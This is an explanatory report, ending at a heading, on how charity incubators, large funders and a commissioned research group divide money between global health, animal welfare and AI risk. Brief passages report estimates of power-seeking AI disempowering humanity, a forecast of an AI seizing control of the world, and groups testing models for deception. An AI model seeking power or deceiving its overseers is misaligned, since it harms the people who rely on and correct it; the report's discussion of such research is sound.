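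The organization still starts with a long list and studies fewer ideas in more depth at each stage. In the year to March 2025, its researchers reduced about 130 ideas on farmed animals to three, about 240 on global health to four, and about 240 on income and growth to four. They also reviewed old recommendations and reissued two, kangaroo care for newborns and wider access to medical oxygen. By then the research team had shrunk to three full-time staff and had changed its methods to work faster.

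Savoie, the co-founder, still liked weighted factor models, and wrote in *Thinking About Decisions as a Weighted Factor Model* (Savoie and Williamson, 2024) that he approaches many decisions this way. He announced in February 2025 that he would step down as chief executive, and a new executive team has since taken over.

Charity Entrepreneurship can launch a top-ranked idea only if it finds founders for it. All four of the global health ideas from that year became organizations, but the accounts record a launch for only one of the three animal ideas, a charity for farmed fish. In September 2025, Williamson and Farestvedt wrote in *Charity Entrepreneurship is bottlenecked by a lack of great animal founders* that the organization could launch all four of its latest animal ideas but expected to struggle to find founders, because most applicants preferred global health.

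The program that starts in February 2027 will be the first for animals only. For this program, researchers will rank "frontier problems" that funders and the industry want someone to solve, and Ambitious Impact will give founders these problems instead of narrowly defined ideas. The researchers are reviewing more than 100 candidates, and founders will get three paid months after the course to look for a solution. This may attract people who want to develop their own idea, but researchers can no longer estimate cost-effectiveness in advance with much precision, since nobody knows yet what the charity will do.

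### Which causes it chooses, and AI

Charity Entrepreneurship ranks ideas only after it has chosen its causes. It covered animal advocacy alone in 2018–2019 and four causes the following year. In 2019–2020, its researchers compared ideas within each cause but not between causes. They planned in advance to select three ideas for animals, two each for policy and family planning, and one for mental health. The best mental health idea would therefore have been chosen over the fourth-best animal idea even if the animal idea did more good.

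Recent estimates are just as hard to compare across causes. Ambitious Impact expects its new road safety charity to prevent the loss of a year of healthy life for $8, or about 46 days per dollar. It expects the farmed fish charity's work on water quality to avert 44.6 "suffering-adjusted days" per dollar. The numbers are close, but the first measures healthy human life and the second measures fish suffering, and the accounts give no way to convert between them.

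Charity Entrepreneurship recommended 12 ideas that year, nine to help people and three to help animals. Its researchers had also begun two rounds on climate, looking for projects that would also help people or animals. They listed no round on AI risk or other global catastrophic risks, and no public ranking appears to compare AI safety with the causes they chose. The organization also trains founders of companies that promise to donate part of their profits. Eight of the first 11 companies use AI, for instance to handle insurance claims or manage property, but the organization chose them to raise money, not to make AI safer.

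Fairless, Murar and Cox used *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)* in June 2026 to announce new research on livelihoods and growth in poorer countries. They named AI and energy transitions among the topics that interested them most. Here the question is how AI affects economic development, rather than how to prevent an AI catastrophe.

The organization's methods would probably rank most work on AI catastrophe low. Its standard questions cover randomized trials, past successes and quick feedback, and a charity trying to prevent an unprecedented disaster would have little of any of these. Suppose such a charity scored 10 for cost-effectiveness, 1 for evidence and 5 for scope. It would get 6.3 with the first set of weights, behind both A and B, whether the 10 stood for ten times their benefit or a million times. The Global Priorities Project multiplied everything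 else by the size of the stakes, so the same charity could easily have come first in its calculations.

### How the charities have done

Charities from the program had reached more than 47 million people by 2025, according to the accounts. Williamson and Farestvedt claim that its animal charities have improved the lives of over a billion animals. Both figures come from the organization itself, and the first may include people who were reached but did not benefit.

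Grants from GiveWell are stronger evidence, because its researchers make their own assessment. Nine of the charities, almost 20% of those launched, have received GiveWell funding, including $7.5 million for five of them between April 2024 and April 2025. The share would be higher if it excluded the animal charities, which GiveWell does not normally fund. But Charity Entrepreneurship takes ideas from GiveWell's research and counted GiveWell's approval as a point in favor of lead paint regulation, so some of this success reflects the two organizations' similar views. Good Ventures is also a major funder of both, and provided about 45% of Ambitious Impact's income that year.

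The estimates for new charities are forecasts. Ambitious Impact expects the Oxygen Access Project, which improves hospitals' supplies of medical oxygen, to save a life for $2,500, compared with about $4,100 per death averted for GiveWell's malaria nets. Selecting ideas partly for their estimated cost-effectiveness favors overestimates, a problem known as the optimizer's curse, so donors have reason to expect a higher cost in practice. Comparing each charity's forecast at launch with its later results would show how large the difference is.

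## How do large funders' own researchers divide money between causes?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has far more money to give than Charity Entrepreneurship's charities could use. For work on human health and incomes, its researchers convert every benefit into one unit and look for grants that meet the same minimum benefit per dollar. They rely on judgment to split money among that work, farm animals and catastrophic risks.

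### Worldview diversification

The policy goes back to *Worldview Diversification* (2016) by Karnofsky, who ran the organization at the time. He compared a malaria charity that saved a year of life for about $100 with campaigns that spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If the campaigns made two years of each hen's life 25% better, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years (200 × 2 × 0.25). The campaigns were then 10,000 times as cost-effective as the charity if a hen's year counts as much as a person's, 100 times if it counts for a hundredth as much, and useless if hens do not suffer in a way that matters. The two options would be similarly cost-effective only by coincidence.

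Someone who only wanted to maximize expected value might therefore put everything behind one worldview. Karnofsky accepted that philanthropists can take such risks, because a donor who achieves nothing does not go bankrupt. He split the money anyway, partly because of diminishing returns. In his example, one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each other one, and giving a worldview ten times the money achieves only twice as much. An equal split gives 9 + 5 = 14 units of good, while putting everything into the best worldview gives 2 × 5 = 10.

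Once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, giving it all the money does more good than splitting the money equally. An uneven split that favors the best worldview does better than either. If every tenfold increase in money doubles the good done, at any scale, the ideal share for the best worldview is 53% when it is five times as good as the others and almost 99% when it is a hundred times as good. Karnofsky conceded that differences of this size would outweigh diminishing returns. But he had so little confidence in the calculations that he thought of the plausible worldviews as being "in the same ballpark of expected value".

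Coefficient Giving now puts more weight on the philosophical argument that worldviews may have no shared scale on which to compare them. *Worldview Diversification* makes this argument and admits that it is controversial. The choice of unit can settle the comparison even when the donor's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a hen counts for 1% as much as a person and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a hen is worth 0.5% of a person on average, so cheap hen campaigns easily beat malaria nets. Measured in hen lives, a person is worth 100 hens on the first view and infinitely many on the second, so the average is infinite and the nets beat the campaigns.

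Karnofsky also imagined people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money will support everyone's favorite causes up to the point of diminishing returns. By his figures, a rich person who keeps a tenth of the money for her own cause still achieves half as much there as she would with all of it, and the others gain a great deal. Funding several causes also has practical benefits, because staff who already work in them can move money quickly if their views change and can advise donors who disagree with one another.

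These arguments don't determine how large each share should be. Coefficient Giving currently uses four worldviews, which favor global health and wellbeing, preventing global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and helping animals as well as people. It divides money among them according to how credible it finds each one overall, and says it has no precise formula. In 2018 the working plan was to give at least half of the money to improving the long-term future and about 10% to "straightforward charity", mainly GiveWell's recommendations. Staff would compare their estimates of the main inputs, but the funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, would decide.

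Trust plays a large part in these decisions. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna recalls that her heart was in global health for most of her time in philanthropy. She came to feel the urgency of AI by watching its progress and trusting the colleagues closest to it. That may well be sensible, but an outsider can't tell from it what evidence would move a cause's share of the money from 30% to 40%.

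### The common bar

Within global health and wellbeing, staff do use a formula. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, calls the questions behind it largely philosophical. The unit is the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Since staff assume that a 1% raise is worth the same to everyone, a dollar for someone who earns $500 is worth 100 units. According to Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, staff value a year of healthy life at 100,000 units. They chose this figure from within the range that most studies give, which is six months' to ten years' income, or $25,000 to $500,000 for someone who earns $50,000.

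A grant's return is its benefit in these units divided by its cost in dollars. The bar is the lowest return that staff normally accept, so a bar of 2,000x means paying at most $50 for a year of healthy life. If one cause has strong proposals that its budget can't cover and another has few or none above the bar, staff can increase the total benefit by moving money from the second to the first.

| Date | Bar | Implied price of a healthy year | Main reason |
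|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 100x | $500 | Cash transfers to poor households could absorb large sums at this rate |
| 2019 | About 1,000x | $50 | GiveWell's charities had unfunded work at about this level |
| 2021 | About 1,000x | $100 | A new weight for health, and more assets |
| July 2022 | 1,100x to 1,200x | $83 to $91 | Not given |
| 2023 | About 2,100x | $48 | Assets had fallen by a third, and staff had found better grants |
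| December 2025 | About 2,000x | $50 | Assets had risen again |
| July 2026 | About 1,000x | $100 | Staff expected much more money in future |

The bar looks unchanged in 2021 because Open Philanthropy doubled the value of a healthy year, from 50,000 to 100,000 units. It also began to count fewer lost years for each child's death, and estimated that its bar fell by about 20% overall, less than the price column suggests. The later changes mostly reflect how much money was available, so a lower bar does not mean that staff think less of their earlier grants.

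Open Philanthropy's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) works through a grant for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an additional treatment for tuberculosis:

1. About 5.5 million people a year would be on standard treatment by the time the final trial ended. If 60% of them took the drug, it would reach 3.3 million.
2. About 6% of patients die. If the drug cut deaths by a tenth, it would save 0.6% of 3.3 million people, or about 19,900 a year.
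3. At 27 healthy years per death, that is roughly 540,000 years, worth $54 billion in the organization's units.
4. The grant would bring adoption forward by one year, with a 40% chance of success. The trial cost $320,000, but later trials and distribution raised the full cost to about $7 million.

The return is 54 billion × 0.4 ÷ 7 million, or about 3,000x. More than a year later, staff thought a 30% chance of success and a three-year speedup would have been better guesses, and that widespread adoption would take ten years longer. With cases falling by 2% a year, those changes raise the return to about 5,700x, an increase larger than the gap between the first estimate and the bar.

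A second example, a method for detecting lead in paint with a handheld scanner, has an estimated return of 6,500x. Open Philanthropy notes that the estimate stays above 2,000x if any single input is set to its most pessimistic value. But if only half as many countries adopt the method and the research deserves half as much credit for the results, both within the stated ranges, the return falls to about 1,600x.

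In 2025 Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each assessed a sample of the other's grants. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that they agreed closely about GiveWell's grants, but that Coefficient Giving's grants looked about three times as good on its own models as on GiveWell's. The two teams share most of their values, yet this gap is larger than the halving of the bar in 2026. The reasons were hard to isolate because different researchers had looked at different sets of grants, but a gap was unsurprising, since GiveWell is more skeptical of policy and research work. Staff say they do not take the estimates literally, and they now give both teams' judgments equal weight when converting between the two scales.

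The bar also has less effect on individual grants than its precision suggests. Berger and Oehlsen explained in 2023 that staff mostly think in annual budgets for each program and often defer to program officers on grants within those budgets. Earlier budget commitments accounted for about 75% of projected internal spending on global health and wellbeing for 2024. Berger and Oehlsen expected the bar to matter most in decisions about new programs, and expected some individual grants to fall below it. Plant (2022), in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy’s Cause Prioritisation Framework*, points out that the framework in practice compares only two outcomes, higher income and longer life.

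### The dispute over animal welfare

The common bar leaves out farm animals. The animal welfare team estimates how many animals a grant helps, how much their lives improve and how much each can suffer, then applies a separate bar. Comparing the two bars therefore doesn't show whether moving a dollar from bed nets to hen welfare would do more good.

In November 2023 Ariel Simnegar argued on the EA Forum that Open Philanthropy should give most of its money for near-term causes to animal welfare. He relied largely on premises the organization had accepted or published, including its aim of doing as much good as possible and its very high estimates of the cost-effectiveness of campaigns to improve hens' welfare. Using Rethink Priorities' estimates of what chickens can feel, he calculated that these campaigns were around a thousand times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. The campaigns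 would still have ranked higher if he had given chickens' welfare much less weight. He asked Open Philanthropy's staff which assumptions justified the existing split.

Emily Oehlsen, replying for the organization, estimated that the next dollar spent on farm animals would do about a fifth as much good as the average dollar in the analysis of past campaigns he had used. She also defended spreading money across moral views instead of acting on one set of moral weights for animals.

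The correction for marginal spending is reasonable, but it cannot close a gap of this size. If we divide Karnofsky's ratio of 10,000 by five and count a hen's year as 1% of a person's, campaigns are still 20 times as good as nets. Later evidence does more damage to Simnegar's case. The Humane League's estimate for 2015 to 2024 is about two hens per dollar, a hundredth of the 2016 figure. On Karnofsky's assumptions about each hen's gain, that buys one hen-year per dollar, and campaigns merely equal nets at a weight of 1%. They would be about 33 times as good at a weight of one-third. (The two counts may not cover the same years of benefit per hen, so the true fall could be smaller.)

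The reply's remaining claim is that the two kinds of good have no common scale. But staff already put health and income on one scale, even though studies of their relative value differ twentyfold. They could answer that the disagreement about hens is different, because some people think a hen's suffering counts for nothing and no study will change their minds. That does not explain why animals should get any particular share, though, and anyone who thinks hens matter even a few percent as much as people still has good reason to want a larger share.

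### Three investigations of AI

Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI since 2015, when most people found the risks speculative. It made it a priority for 2019 to set up a "worldview investigations" function to examine the debatable beliefs behind its choice of causes and invite criticism of them. Its researchers later published three long reports on AI.

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI might become powerful enough to transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with the human brain, a human lifetime of learning and all of evolution. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and developers would spend more. Her median estimate was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating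 AI research, a lower requirement, would be enough.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimated the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070. He multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before:

- 65% that advanced AI able to plan and act strategically becomes feasible
- 80% that people have strong incentives to build it
- 40% that building safe versions is much harder than building attractive but unsafe ones
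- 65% that some systems seek power in ways that do great damage
- 40% that this leaves humanity permanently disempowered
- 95% that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe

The product is about 5%, and in 2022 he revised it to more than 10%. Modest increases in several figures are enough to double it: raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would give about 10%.

In 2023 Tom Davidson modeled how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to all of it. His model included a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and his median estimate was about three years. By 2025 he had moved to the research group Forethought, where he and a colleague studied improvements in software alone. They thought there was about a 60% chance that, once AI had automated AI research, more than three years of progress would happen in less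 than one year. Both estimates imply little time to react, though they measure different things.

The reports could inform decisions about how urgent the work was and which scenarios to prepare for. But they did not start the AI program, and no published formula turned their figures into a budget. When the organization explained its rapid growth in 2026, it cited recent advances in AI, the revenue of AI companies and its staff's use of the technology.

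### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's algorithm

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, uses a procedure called the S-process. Several recommenders read the applications. For each application, they draw a curve showing how much good they think the next dollar would do, depending on how much the applicant has already received. Each funder then decides how much weight to give each recommender. Software allocates the money a little at a time, with the recommenders taking turns to fund whatever they value most given the money already allocated. The recommenders discuss their views and can revise their curves, and the funders make the final decisions.

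Suppose a funder has $300,000 and trusts Ana with two-thirds of it and Ben with the rest. The table shows how much good each of them expects from an organization's first and second $100,000:

| Recommender | Organization P | Organization Q | Organization R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, then 6 | 7, then 3 | 0, then 0 |
| Ben | 0, then 0 | 5, then 2 | 9, then 3 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to P. Ben then gives $100,000 to R. Ana gives her next $100,000 to Q, because she scores Q's first $100,000 at 7 and P's second at 6, so each organization gets $100,000. If the funder had used a weighted average of their scores instead, P's second $100,000 would have scored 4 and R's first 3, and R would have received nothing. The S-process deliberately favors organizations that at least one recommender is excited about.

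In this way the fund specifies the diminishing returns that Karnofsky described only roughly. It divides the money among recommenders, whereas Coefficient Giving divides it among worldviews. Ana and Ben don't need to agree on a unit of good. However, the result depends heavily on who the recommenders are, and a panel of AI specialists would be unlikely to conclude that most of the budget should go to hens.

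Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors instead of dividing one main funder's money between causes. Its researchers investigate possible grants, mostly on AI and other catastrophic risks, and recommend them to individual donors or to Longview's pooled funds. A donor who asks Longview for help with AI has already largely chosen a cause. Large funders also buy research from outside groups such as Rethink Priorities.

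### How much goes to AI

Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, writes that Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, joined to study global health and was a bit skeptical of the focus on risks such as AI. The organization now spends heavily on both. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports totals of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and more than $1 billion expected in 2026 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

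Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that the organization directed just over $1 billion in 2025, so the figure for that year was about a third of the total. More than $200 million of the total came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. Work to help people and farm animals received over $400 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

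The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller and more concentrated. It recommended about $34 million in its 2025 round, roughly 86% of it for AI.

Funding for global health is growing quickly too. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Staff expected Good Ventures and other donors to have much more to give later, so they wanted to fund good programs now and help them grow. They also calculated that their new bar of 1,000x equals about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, while GiveWell (2026) was funding only programs that reached at least 6 times that benchmark. On those figures, moving money to GiveWell would do more good than spending it on Coefficient Giving's own weakest grants in global health.

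Staff disagree about whether diversification adds anything to this reasoning. Berger sees some extra value in having safer, better-evidenced grants alongside riskier ones, but his colleague Otis Reid thinks the comparison of returns already accounts for that. Dalva argued on the EA Forum that giving GiveWell more was a bad decision under a wide range of beliefs about AI and other issues. The comparison with GiveWell's bar cannot address that objection because it covers only global health and wellbeing. AI safety and GiveWell's recommendations are each due to receive about $1 billion in 2026, and Coefficient Giving has published no estimate of where the last dollar does more good.

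## How does Rethink Priorities work as a commissioned research organization?

Rethink Priorities has been answering research questions for Coefficient Giving since at least 2021. It also works for dozens of other clients, and uses grants and donations to study questions that no client has commissioned.

### Growth, and a smaller staff

In 2017 Marcus Davis and Peter Hurford (now Wildeford) were working on a charity that sent text messages to remind new parents in India to vaccinate their children. They recall in *Five Years of Rethink Priorities* that they were sure animal welfare mattered but didn't know which ways of helping animals worked, or how to compare long shots with GiveWell's top charities. In January 2018 they founded Rethink Priorities as a project of another charity, Rethink Charity, according to their *Rethink Priorities Plans for 2019*. They promised to close it if it had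 no discernible impact within a year.

Rethink Priorities roughly tripled in size in 2022. By mid-2023 it had 70 core staff, and Norman and Wong (2023), reviewing its first five years, counted 130 people including contractors and the staff of projects it sponsored. It had just lost funding that donors had promised, and it wanted $15.1 million for its plans through 2024, more than the about $14 million it had spent since its founding.

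The staff has since shrunk. *Rethink Priorities*, an entry in the On Think Tanks directory of research organizations, lists 46 people for 2025, but it may be partly out of date because it still names both founders as leaders. In 2025 Davis was in his first full year as sole chief executive, having previously run the organization with Wildeford, who had moved to projects on AI. In *AMA Peter Wildeford co CEO at Rethink Priorities*, a question-and-answer session from July 2023, Wildeford described Davis as the more careful of the two, at the risk of going too slowly, and himself as the more visionary, at the risk of chaos.

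In November 2025 Davis, Greig and colleagues (2025), in *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs*, set a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 and said that the organization could use at least $9.3 million. They estimated spending for 2025 as follows:

| Department | Spending in 2025 | Example of its work that year |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | $1,595,000 | A plan for fish welfare in Europe, drawn up with 18 organizations |
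| Global health and development | $1,035,000 | 12 commissioned projects and a guide for donors to the US aid cuts |
| Worldview investigations | $825,000 | A model of consciousness in AI systems |
| Surveys and data analysis | $355,000 | Surveys on how people use language models |
| AI strategy | $25,000 | Preparations for a new team |
| Core operations | $1,915,000 | Support for all departments |

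The total is $5.75 million, excluding fundraising staff, sponsored projects and a think tank that was about to become independent. Much of the cost of research is overhead. In 2023 Wildeford estimated that adding one researcher would cost about $174,000 a year. Only half of that was salary, and the rest was $28,000 for taxes, benefits, equipment and travel, $31,000 for operations and $28,000 for management.

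In August 2026 Rethink Priorities was looking for a new director of global health and for someone to test where AI can reliably help with its research.

### One commission, from question to report

Charity Navigator, a website that rates more than 230,000 charities, wanted to know whether it could score them all by impact. It could spare about one person for a year to build the system, and much less to maintain it. Rethink Priorities answered the question in *Impact ranking database*, which took about 100 hours in April and May 2024.

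The researchers first established that their client, Charity Navigator, preferred to rank charities within each cause, because that is how its users choose. They said that a single measure, such as improvements in wellbeing, could in principle make all charities comparable, but they mainly followed the client's preference. They also argued that ranking charities by impact requires ranking them by cost-effectiveness.

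They then tried the idea on health and on arts and culture. Health had an obvious measure, the cost of preventing the loss of a year of healthy life, but they found no workable definition of impact for arts and culture. Even with the client's help, they struggled to name arts charities that should clearly score high or low, and they thought this alone might make the project fail.

Finally, they examined three ways of producing the scores and advised against all of them:

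- **Machine learning.** Someone would first have to evaluate a large number of charities by hand to train the program, and it might still perform poorly.
- **Language models.** Tax forms contain too little information to judge cost-effectiveness, and collecting more from charities' websites would take too much work.
- **A ranking of interventions.** Each charity would get the score of the type of work it does, but existing categories put strong and weak charities together.

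A system that misjudged just 1% of 230,000 charities would also give 2,300 of them grounds to complain. The researchers recommended a short list of highly effective charities, divided by cause, and a lesson for donors on how to choose. Charity Navigator had already published such a list using recommendations from Giving Green, which evaluates climate charities.

An editorial note at the front says that Charity Navigator does not necessarily endorse the conclusions. It adds that some of the reasoning, especially on the arts, goes beyond the researchers' expertise, and that the client should check the claims before investing money. These warnings are sensible, given that the work took two and a half weeks of one person's time. The advice on language models is probably the most dated. Newer models can gather and read charities' websites far more easily, but they can't supply evidence that the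 charities never collected.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, commissioned 78% of the 23 reports that the global health team completed between 2021 and mid-2023. Most of the 23 examined a single topic or intervention, such as hypertension or better weather forecasts, and the findings helped the funder decide what else to consider supporting. In the weather review, the researchers stated how confident they were in their claims and how long they had spent on them. In 2025 the team wrote a follow-up report for Open Philanthropy on strengthening health systems as a possible new cause, and studied how to improve census figures and estimates of the harm each disease does.

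Open Philanthropy's calculations depend on disease estimates. In its tuberculosis example, the return on the grant is proportional to the number of patients who die. The global health team's research on fungal disease, described by Davis and colleagues, shows how poor such estimates can be. The usual figure of more than 1.7 million deaths a year is extrapolated mainly from a few studies, and the experts the team consulted thought it was probably too low. The team projected that the burden could reach two to three times its current level by 2040.

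### Who pays, and who chooses the question

Clients who commission research choose the question and have a say in what is published. They edit and approve reports before publication, so a report often appears several months after the work ends. Some reports are never published. Wildeford said that Rethink Priorities had published less than half of its research from 2022, partly because some of it was confidential and partly because clients don't pay for the time needed to prepare reports for the public. In 2023 the global health team had more than 30 finished reports that it lacked the money to publish.

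A grant usually ties the money to a cause or project but leaves the researchers more freedom within it. In March 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy recommended up to $1.5 million over three years for the global health team's general operations. That team can spend the money on questions it chooses, but the animal welfare team can't use it. Grants can also pay for subjects that have few other supporters. Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $915,000 on invertebrates by the end of 2026, all from grants and donations restricted to that purpose.

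Only unrestricted donations let Rethink Priorities choose both the cause and the question, and these made up just 25% of its revenue in 2023. The global health team spent 5 to 10% of its time on independent research in 2025, which for a team of eight is less than one full-time person. The team aims for 20% in 2026. One independent project costs about $30,000 to $60,000.

Rethink Priorities' research across causes has depended on grants and donations. Its *2025 results* credits flexible funding for the start of the Moral Weight Project, which compares the welfare of different species, for early work on digital consciousness, and for improvements to its tools for donors. Foundations and individuals support the Worldview Investigations team, which now does most of its research across causes. In late 2025 the team wanted another $825,000 for comparing causes, equal to its total spending that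 year, and said that few funders support such research.

Clients rarely order research that compares causes, and they have good reason not to. A foundation with a program on reproductive health wants to know how to run that program well, and has little use for a report on whether it should fund shrimp welfare instead. The benefits are also spread across many donors. Suppose a study costs $50,000 and would be worth $20,000 to each of ten funders. Its total value would be $200,000, but no single funder would gain by paying for it alone.

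### What it has done on AI

Rethink Priorities began working on AI governance in early 2022. In 2023 it decided that nearly all its work on the long-term future would focus on AI, because it considered the risk unusually large and urgent even among existential risks. Wildeford gave a forecast for 2100: a 9% chance that an AI acting on its own initiative controls the world, a further 1% that such an AI has killed everyone, and 4% that a dictator rules the world with the help of AI. He thought it 73% likely that the world would look broadly as it did in 2023, allowing for ordinary technological and social change. These were his own views, not the organization's, and he called them incomplete and still changing. He was unsure whether a global moratorium on advanced AI would be a good idea, because developers might accumulate computing power during the pause and then make sudden progress that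 is hard to control.

The AI Governance and Strategy team studied four subjects: control over computing power, China, how AI companies govern themselves, and US regulation. It produced quick analyses for decisions that governments and companies were about to make. In 2023 it wanted to hire people to study how the United States should change its 2022 export restrictions on advanced chips, which regulations would backfire, and what the leading proposals for governing AI left out.

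The team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works mainly on policy in Washington, with Wildeford as its chief advisory executive. It was due to separate fully from Rethink Priorities in 2026, partly because it needed different operational support. Rethink Priorities staff saw plenty of useful work on AI outside Washington, so the organization then planned a new AI Strategy team to look for gaps in the field and help start projects to fill them. Davis and colleagues wanted $270,000 for two researchers or $525,000 for four.

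In 2023 the survey team polled a nationally representative sample of Americans and found that people were cautious about AI and favored federal regulation, but thought other dangers, such as nuclear war, were more likely to cause human extinction. The team also tested messages for a British think tank, which learned that the phrase "our children's children's children" worked well for winning support for policies against existential risk. Such findings help campaigners choose words but are not evidence about how large the risk is. In 2025, with Open Philanthropy's support, the team surveyed the general public, workers and heavy users about how they use language models and what effects the models have.

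The work on digital consciousness addresses whether AI systems might matter morally. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what makes a being conscious, so the Worldview Investigations team built a model that checks AI systems for the traits that matter under each of many theories. In the simplest version, someone might have a credence of 0.2 in a theory under which a system has a 30% chance of being conscious, and 0.8 in theories under which the chance is 1%. The combined probability is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 6.8%. Almost all of it comes from the first theory, so the result depends as much on the choice of credences as on the study of the system.

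New York University's Center for Minds, Ethics, and Policy held a workshop on the model in 2025 with experts from major AI companies and universities, and the team planned to publish the model in early 2026. The team also produced what Davis and colleagues call the first systematic estimate of how many digital minds might exist by 2050. A donor would need both the model and the estimate to judge the size of the problem, since a huge number of digital minds matters little if none of them can feel anything. For 2026, the team planned experiments on how willing AI systems are to take risks and whether that changes when they interact with systems that take more risks.

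Rethink Priorities also helps other organizations that work on AI. For a fee, its Special Projects program receives donations for new projects, runs their payroll and hires their staff. The projects expected to spend about $7.7 million in 2025, more than Rethink Priorities' own departments. They included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Truthful AI, which studies emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, says the program helped his group hire quickly and maintained his visa. The projects do their own research, but this practical support may be among Rethink Priorities' larger contributions to AI safety.

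### Is it better to have a client?

The founders learned why it helps to have a client by doing research that nobody had asked for. In 2019 they published a careful assessment of whether to fund a project called Donational, and later admitted that there had been "little to no demand for this type of work". Wildeford and Davis think their biggest early mistake was not working out from the start who would use each project and how to influence that person's decision. A client who pays for an answer probably has a decision to make. Family Empowerment Media, a charity that asked Rethink Priorities to check its analysis of a possible new area of work, reports that the answer directly affected its choice.

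But clients can steer the research. Wildeford said in 2023 that Rethink Priorities has to "follow the money". He saw some benefit in this because donors' priorities provide a check on the researchers' own, but he thought the donors' priorities were unlikely to be the best ones. Norman and Wong acknowledged that relying heavily on a few donors restricted which projects the organization could take on, and that losing one major donor's interest would severely limit its impact.

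Since then Rethink Priorities has looked for more clients. In 2025 it worked with 84, including the Gates Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. That makes it less vulnerable, though the number of clients doesn't show how much each one pays. Open Philanthropy's grant to the global health team alone could provide up to $500,000 a year, nearly half of the team's budget for 2026. Open Philanthropy also promised to match unrestricted donations to the team, up to $400,000. The new clients don't solve the problem of narrow questions either. The Gates Foundation wanted to know how many people in East Africa could be reached by improving access to credit, and at what cost. The answer is useful to its staff but doesn't help a donor choose between causes.

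A researcher who depends on a client may also hesitate to give unwelcome advice. The Charity Navigator report is some evidence against this, since the researchers rejected every method they examined. However, the client had asked for a feasibility study, so "no" was an acceptable answer. It would be harder to tell a major funder that one of its main programs should close, and the public can't check how often researchers do this because many reports remain private.

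Rethink Priorities is responding by seeking more flexible funding and promising more openness. For 2026, Davis and colleagues promised to publish methods, discuss limitations and null results candidly, and track what each department achieves. The founders had made tracking their impact a principle in 2018, but five years later they admitted that they had done too little of it in public because it took time from work that funders wanted more.

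Outside scrutiny would help too, but in 2023 Wildeford said Rethink Priorities had declined to be reviewed by Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, because it lacked time and wanted to stay free to criticize the evaluator's research. That independence has some value, but Rethink Priorities also raises money in the fields it assesses. In August 2026 it published an estimate that five organizations working on wild animals could use another $3.16 million to $8.23 million in 2027. Each organization supplied its own figures, and one of the five was Rethink Priorities' own animal welfare department.

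## How did Rethink Priorities put animals and humans on one scale?

A donor who chooses malaria nets over cage-free campaigns implies that sparing about 8,200 hens from cages is worth less than averting one death. Few donors would state such a rate if asked. According to Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, people often make these trade-offs from habit or from whatever strikes them as most shocking. Nobody can check an unstated rate, and it may change from one decision to the next. A funder might reject a hen campaign as if hens hardly mattered, then pay for shrimp welfare at a price that makes sense only if a shrimp matters more than a hen.

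Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which the philosopher Bob Fischer led from May 2021 to February 2023, aimed to express gains for animals in healthy human years. Animal scientists can judge whether one hen is faring better than another, but Fischer's *Weighing Animal Welfare* (Oxford University Press, 2024) says there is no accepted method for comparing a hen with a pig or a person. Some effective altruists had asked themselves how much chicken welfare they would trade for a year of healthy human life. *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* argues that this measures how much people value chickens rather than how much they ought to.

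### Four assumptions

The researchers made the question manageable by assuming four things:

- **Utilitarianism:** people ought to bring about as much expected welfare as possible.
- **Hedonism:** welfare consists entirely of experiences that feel good or bad.
- **Valence symmetry:** a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity change welfare by equal amounts.
- **Unitarianism:** equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

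If all four assumptions hold, a hen's pain matters less than a person's only if it is less intense. The researchers therefore tried to estimate each species' welfare range, the difference between the best and worst states an animal can experience at a given moment. For humans, they set the top of the range at the average welfare of an average person in full health, which makes it easy to convert the results into healthy years.

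A welfare range of one-third means that a chicken's best and worst moments are about a third as intense as a person's. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, because people also live much longer. Lifespan matters for comparing whole lives, but a cage-free campaign improves a fixed period of a hen's life, so the welfare range is enough to compare its benefits.

### From traits to a number

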